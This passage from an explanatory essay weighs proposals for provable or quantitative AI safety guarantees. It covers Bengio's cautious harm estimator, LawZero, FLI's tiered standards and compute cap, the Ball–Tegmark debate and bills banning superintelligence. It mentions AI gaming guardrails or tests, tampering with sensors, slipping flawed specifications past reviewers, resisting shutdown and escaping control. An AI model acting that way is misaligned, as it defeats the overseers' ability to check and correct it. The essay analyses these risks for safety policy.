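| 0.016 | A, B and C | 1 in 100 | Block | 95% |

The last column follows from the condition on α. With a prior of one third, 95 percent confidence means δ = 0.05, so α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Northlake could approve the order by choosing α = 0.10, but the mathematics would then support its limit with less than 70 percent confidence. A regulator who set only the 1 in 100,000 threshold would have left the choice of α, which matters more, to the company.

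The cautious estimate can be lower than an average of the three predictions. If the verifier weights the predictions by their posteriors, the average risk is about 2 in 10,000. This is twice the limit that Northlake gets with α = 0.05, because the average still gives a little weight to theory C.

More evidence could change the decision quickly. If Northlake got three more laboratory results, each twice as likely under theory A as under either rival, the probabilities of B and C would each fall by a factor of eight relative to A's. Both theories would then be below the cut-off for 95 percent confidence, so the limit would drop to 1 in a million and the machine could make the sequence.

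That still leaves a 5 percent chance that the limit fails at some point. If the risk would then be 1 in 100, this possibility alone contributes 5 in 10,000, which is 50 times Northlake's threshold. To reduce the contribution to 1 in 100,000, δ has to be 1 in 1,000 and α below 1 in 3,000. Ruling out both rivals would then take nine such results instead of three. Making the allowed chance of error 50 times smaller therefore takes only six more experiments, which is encouraging for this approach.

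But the experiments must be able to distinguish the theories. Researchers can't infect people to test theory C, and if A and C predict the same result for every permissible test, no amount of data will distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case. Under one theory, the system's harm signal means that harm has happened, and under another it means that the sensors have recorded harm. Both theories make the same predictions while the sensors work, so data from that period doesn't change their relative probability. A small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set, and the system can then avoid tampering with the sensors, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

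The number of theories is also a problem. With a million theories that start out equally probable, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 1 in 20 million. A single theory that predicts harm could then stop an order, even with a probability that small. Leaving out strange theories would make the system more useful, but the guarantee would no longer apply if the true theory were among them.

### The exploding slot machine

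Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a small simulation. An AI agent chooses among ten levers, each of which gives a random reward. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and each is a theory about how the rewards are determined. The agent learns from every reward it receives.

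If a reward exceeds a certain amount, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each safeguard. They compared their own rules with a safeguard that used the average prediction and with one that was given the true theory.

With α close to 0, the main rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as the average prediction, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes the reverse. The simpler rule was also very cautious, although the game violated its assumption of independent data.

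Even the safeguard that used the true risks was unsafe if its threshold was too loose. With a 10 percent threshold, it could allow 25 actions in a row, each with a 10 percent risk, which would cause an explosion in about 93 percent of games.

In the researchers' tests, the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory promised, even for values of α too large for the guarantee to apply. However, this result came mostly from actions that weren't very dangerous. When an action had a true risk of 50 percent and α was large, the estimate was usually too low. A regulator who saw only the overall success rate would have missed these underestimates of serious risk.

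With 1,024 theories, the computer could calculate every posterior directly. Theories about the real world would be far more numerous and complicated, and Bengio and colleagues expect to need neural networks to approximate the calculation. Their proof does not cover those networks' errors. An AI whose actions the system keeps blocking might learn to propose actions that exploit these errors. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems, along with how to turn a rule in ordinary language into a probability of harm and how to keep the system from being far too cautious.

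### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal, which is developing what it calls the Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that companies train today's assistants to please people, which can give the assistants goals that nobody intended. LawZero trains the central part of the Scientist AI, the Predictor, only to describe the world accurately, never to act or take part in a conversation.

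Such a system could supply the cautious estimate of harm for another company's AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. If Heron proposed a DNA sequence, the Scientist AI would estimate the harm and could block the order.

LawZero has since published a formal safety case for the Predictor, arguing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other because the honesty that makes the predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. If so, this would help with one problem in the 2024 paper, because a guardrail with goals of its own might let dangerous actions through. But an honest predictor can still be mistaken, and a guardrail for Heron would have to be right about sequences unlike any in its training data.

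The safety case also has to hold for the system that LawZero trains. LawZero (2026) said that the computing resources NVIDIA donated to the project in July 2026 would be essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. The theory is therefore much more developed than the evidence from large models.

### Can anyone build the models and specifications?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of provable safety, objects that nobody has usable world models or specifications for the dangers that matter most. Northlake's example supports him. It is easy to specify that a machine must not make any sequence on a list, but guaranteeing that no customer will ever cause an epidemic requires a model of human biology, laboratories and criminals.

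Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model does not have to be complete and can include its own uncertainty. They add that any other method of making AI safe also relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI could take over only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough to model accurately.

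The last argument is clever but incomplete. A burglar needs only one way into a building, but an architect who guarantees that nobody can get in has to consider all of them. An AI might likewise find one plan that works even if nobody can model every plan that might work. The AI's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network in a form that an auditor can't examine.

Proponents would start by specifying narrow rules. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without a valid password, and set aside harder requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues add chips that work only in permitted places and DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens. These would be worth having, and they answer Dickson's objection for some parts of the problem, but not for a general-purpose model, whose users might ask for almost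 anything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help with specifications by suggesting them, criticizing them and finding cases in which two candidates conflict. But a checker can establish only that a program meets its specification. If an AI proposes a specification with a subtle gap and the human reviewers miss it, a system can be proved to meet that specification and still be unsafe.

### Is proof possible at all?

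The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks a literal proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes similar doubts from other researchers. Ben Goertzel pointed out that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also suspected that people could prove safety only for an imaginary advanced AI that needed impossibly large computers.

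Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply to the point about physics. Today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Their guarantees are also statements about a model, and they do not claim to prove that nothing will ever go wrong. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ shows how much confidence remains if the model has errors.

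This largely concedes MIRI's point, since a proof about a model is not a literal proof about the world. The concession matters most for Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim that humanity should accept nothing less than proof. They would reply that proofs can extend down to the hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. But someone still has to measure whether the real sensors match their mathematical description, and that measurement can be wrong.

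Goertzel's concern about complexity is harder to assess. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid it by replacing neural networks with ordinary programs made of small parts, each with its own proof. This could work for a system as capable as Heron only if people or machines can extract what a large neural network knows. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro were relying on future progress to make that possible.

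### Will AI make proofs cheap?

Proponents' answer to many of these difficulties is that AI will do the work. The evidence that it can is strongest for writing proofs. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in a large computer-checked library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 percent in 2022.

They expected further gains from breaking long proofs into parts. If the number of possible proofs doubles with each added symbol, a proof of 40 symbols is one of about a trillion candidates. If an AI can split the proof into two parts of 20 symbols each, it has to search only about two million. Ammann's plan cites a 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese system that learns to divide theorems this way, and a paper by Hubert and colleagues in *Nature* on formal mathematics at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad.

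Contest problems come with an exact statement of what to prove, so these results provide little evidence about world models or specifications. Software is a more demanding test because someone must first write down what a large program should do. People have verified a few important programs, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), but only with enormous effort.

So far AI has sped up writing software more than verifying it. In one test that Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She thinks the ability to check such work has not kept pace. ARIA's decision to cancel its £18 million machine learning strand shows that it expects general models to become good at proofs without special help. It still regards production-grade software as an open question, as its £22 million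 for new projects shows.

A proof checker also limits how much people need to trust the AI. In ordinary programming, a model can sometimes cheat by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. This is much harder with a proof, which has to cover every case in the specification. Still, Ammann acknowledges that AI's usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable it is. An untrustworthy AI can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could help write a specification that leaves out a danger its users are worried about.

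## Tiered guarantees and prohibition until scientists agree

A regulator can ask for audits, numerical bounds or proofs depending on the system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, takes this approach in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It counts how many of three traits a system has to a high degree. Strong autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex actions in the world with little human oversight. Strong generality means handling tasks the developers did not train the system for, and learning new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

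| Tier | Systems | Needed before training | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantees: safety audits by national authorities, including attacks by testers |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Quantitative guarantees: an approved assessment that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorized level |
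| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal guarantees: certified formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A developer needs approval in every country where people can use the system. The institute does not propose a figure for the "authorized" level of risk.

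Counting traits is a rough guide to danger. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2, so its developer would need an approved bound on the risk of major harm. A narrow model with expert skill in virology might have only one of the traits and need only an audit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) presents similar tiers but would probably place such a model in a higher one. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the institute but wrote the essay in his own name.

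### Where a leading model of 2026 would fall

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was new when the institute wrote its proposal, was in Tier 2 because it was general and had expert-level ability. A newer general model such as GPT-6 Astra would be in Tier 3 if it is also strongly autonomous. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, a level for models that can attack well-protected systems with little or no human help. The institute's definition of strong autonomy covers agents that do this or that work unsupervised for hours on other complicated tasks.

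OpenAI would therefore have needed a government's approval of its safety plan before it trained Astra. Before release, it would have had to prove that Astra met specifications for cybersecurity, controllability and robustness to malicious use, and would never resist being turned off. Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate in OpenAI's tests would not have been enough, because a proof has to cover every possible request. Someone would also have to define malicious use precisely enough to prove anything about it. Nobody can produce such a proof for a neural network of Astra's size. The institute expects AI to write verifiable programs that could replace such networks. Until then, its third tier would in effect ban the leading models now on sale.

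OpenAI could dispute the classification. On a measure of general intelligence that Tegmark helped design, GPT-5 reached only 57 percent of human level and was especially weak in long-term memory. A regulator would have to decide how many gaps a model can have and still count as expert "across a broad range of tasks".

A developer might also try to avoid the third tier by removing a trait. Suppose Northlake sells its model Heron only as a chatbot that cannot take actions. Under the institute's wording, Heron is weak in autonomy, so Northlake needs a numerical bound instead of a proof. Aguirre closes this gap by also counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. If a customer could connect Heron to a web browser in an afternoon, Heron would still be in the third tier.

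The scheme prohibits any model above the compute cap, whatever its traits. When Aguirre proposed the same cap in March 2025, no one had trained a model with that much computation. He would also count the computation used to prepare the data. If Northlake used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train Heron on text written by a larger model, and training that model had taken 8 × 10²⁶, Heron's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷ and Northlake could not release it. But if Northlake trained ten versions of Heron and its staff picked the best, the computation used to train the other nine would not count.

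A fixed cap on computation becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for the same image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that used 10²⁷ operations with about 6 × 10²⁵, far below the cap. He would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, or raise it once safety had reached, for example, "the level of provable safety guarantees".

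### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability together with "a reason to believe that number". This definition is a useful test of the institute's three kinds of guarantee. The qualitative kind doesn't meet it, because an audit produces no probability. A formal proof meets it for the events its specification covers, because it gives them a probability of zero and is itself the reason to believe that number.

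The definition includes both quantities that Ord and colleagues separated, since the reason determines how likely the number is to be right. However, it does not specify how good the reason must be. Northlake could offer a figure of 1 in 100,000 and give its employees' judgment as the reason, and a regulator would need another rule to reject it.

Aguirre's requirements for the third tier are looser than the institute's. He asks for a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm but does not insist on formal verification, so a developer could combine proofs about some parts of a system with tests of others. However, his specifications also include "alignment with human values", which may be harder to define than anything on the institute's list.

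The Future of Life Institute cites nuclear power to show that quantitative guarantees are normal. It claims that a US nuclear plant can operate only if government-appointed experts approve a study putting its annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. That figure appears to be too low by a factor of 100. The US limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year, which Tegmark used in a debate later in 2025. Nuclear power is still a precedent for quantitative guarantees, because nuclear companies do have to calculate the risk. But a regulator that copied US nuclear practice into the second tier would allow 100 times the risk that the institute's readers would expect.

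### Scientific consensus as the standard

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

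The word "will" makes this a demanding condition. Even if researchers proved that superintelligence could be built safely, scientists would still have to agree that the companies or governments building it would follow the safe design, which is partly a judgment about people.

The statement does not define who counts as a scientist. AI researchers are the obvious choice, but many of those who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Excluding them would remove a conflict of interest but also much of the expertise. Security specialists could advise on theft and misuse, and Chinese researchers would need a say if the prohibition were to be worldwide. Each choice could change the result, so whoever chose the scientists would have a good deal of power over it.

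The statement also does not specify what share of scientists must agree. The risk can be large even when a very high share do. If 95 of 100 scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and consider that safe, while the other five put it at 1 in 5, the average estimate is about 1.1 percent. Even the majority's figure is 100 times the 1 in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* gives as an example limit for loss of control. A vote records only how many people find the risk acceptable, and they may disagree about how large it is and how much risk is acceptable.

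Scientists can also be wrong when they agree. If a thousand of them rely on the same theory, a flaw in it would mislead them all. For example, the institute recalls in its own safety standards that six years earlier most scientists had thought AI as fluent as GPT-4 was decades away.

Tegmark says scientists broadly agree that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, and the wide spread in their risk estimates shows that they don't agree it will be safe. This lack of consensus is a reason to wait now. Requiring consensus would work much less well as a test for when to stop waiting, because the answer would then depend on whose views counted and how many scientists had to agree.

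Public buy-in is a separate matter because people might reject a perfectly safe superintelligence that left them without work or power, or accept a dangerous one. Tegmark cites a poll in which 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but the statement does not specify how much public support lifting the prohibition would require.

### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against the statement in a debate with Tegmark, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reproduces. He thinks a ban based on any legal definition of superintelligence would cover things people want. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and outperformed every human at coding and legal reasoning. A ban might cover this AI even though he expects it not to threaten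 anyone's control of the world.

Ball also thinks a ban would obstruct the research needed to lift it. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, he argued, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them under restrictions. If only an approved group may do that, it gets a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Tegmark didn't answer this directly, but he pointed out that society already accepts such limits on other research. He cannot work with plutonium in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be. His example shows that restricted research is possible, but it doesn't resolve Ball's worry about who would control it.

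On definitions, Tegmark replied that a law need not mention superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that the risks are small enough. He said the statement was deliberately vague because a broad moral demand can create the political will for experts to work out the details.

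Under Tegmark's version, a panel with no financial stake weighs one company's quantitative evidence and decides, even if the rest of the profession disagrees. This is more workable than requiring consensus, but it is a different standard. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

Ball doubted that the new version would work either. He said aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive claims about a plane's parts, such as that its turbine blades meet a certain standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. If someone could write similar claims for AI, with tests to match, he would support them, and he expects companies would run the tests voluntarily. Tegmark suggested starting with one "very light requirement", a good quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the US government. Showing this for a highly capable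 model would be among the hardest things anyone has asked of a developer.

Ball also feared that a licensing body's remit would grow. He said he would not worry much about a law that had the nine Supreme Court justices vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he would not support it. But he expected a real regulator to consider job losses too, and threatened industries to use it to block useful models. Tegmark agreed that this could become very political.

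Ball and Tegmark disagreed most about the burden of proof. Ball wants persuasive evidence of how an extinction would happen before the government imposes a system of advance approval. Tegmark cited thalidomide in response, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects its makers had not foreseen. He said incorrectly that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The US Food and Drug Administration had withheld approval because it found the evidence of safety inadequate, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries. The real history supports his argument better than his version does, because the regulator protected the public without having to predict the harm.

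The debate's host, Liron Shapira, thought Tegmark and Ball disagreed about policy because they estimated the danger differently. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if AI stays unregulated. Ball put the chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe within ten years at about 0.01 percent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Spread evenly over the decade, Ball's estimate is 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times Russell's limit for extinction. A regulator that adopted Russell's limit would therefore have to refuse approval even if Ball's estimate were right.

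### Bills to ban superintelligence

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links bills in Britain and the United States to growing fears that AI will escape human control. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban, according to Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Miotti argues that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

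In March 2026, a U.S. draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement's demand for scientific consensus in support of a moratorium on new data centres, but did not make consensus a legal test. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) the next day. Under the act, the moratorium would end when Congress enacted laws to protect the public from AI, whether or not scientists had reached a consensus.

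Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its ban is permanent, so Congress would have to change the law to lift it, even if all scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. People who break it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

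For less extreme systems, the bill is closer to a licensing scheme. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy their systems. Sanders says the country's "most knowledgeable scientists" would develop the rules, but this would not require scientific consensus. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the Future of Life Institute's cap. Developers could not modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause. Read literally, that could stop Northlake from retraining Heron to repair a broken safeguard.

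The sponsors have already had trouble with the definition, as Ball predicted. An early summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors were describing AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That objection is harder to make under the later wording, because matching human abilities is no longer enough on its own, but a court would still have to decide when a system is capable enough to disempower humanity.

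Both versions of the bill went to committee. Before the November midterm elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, has since urged Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda.
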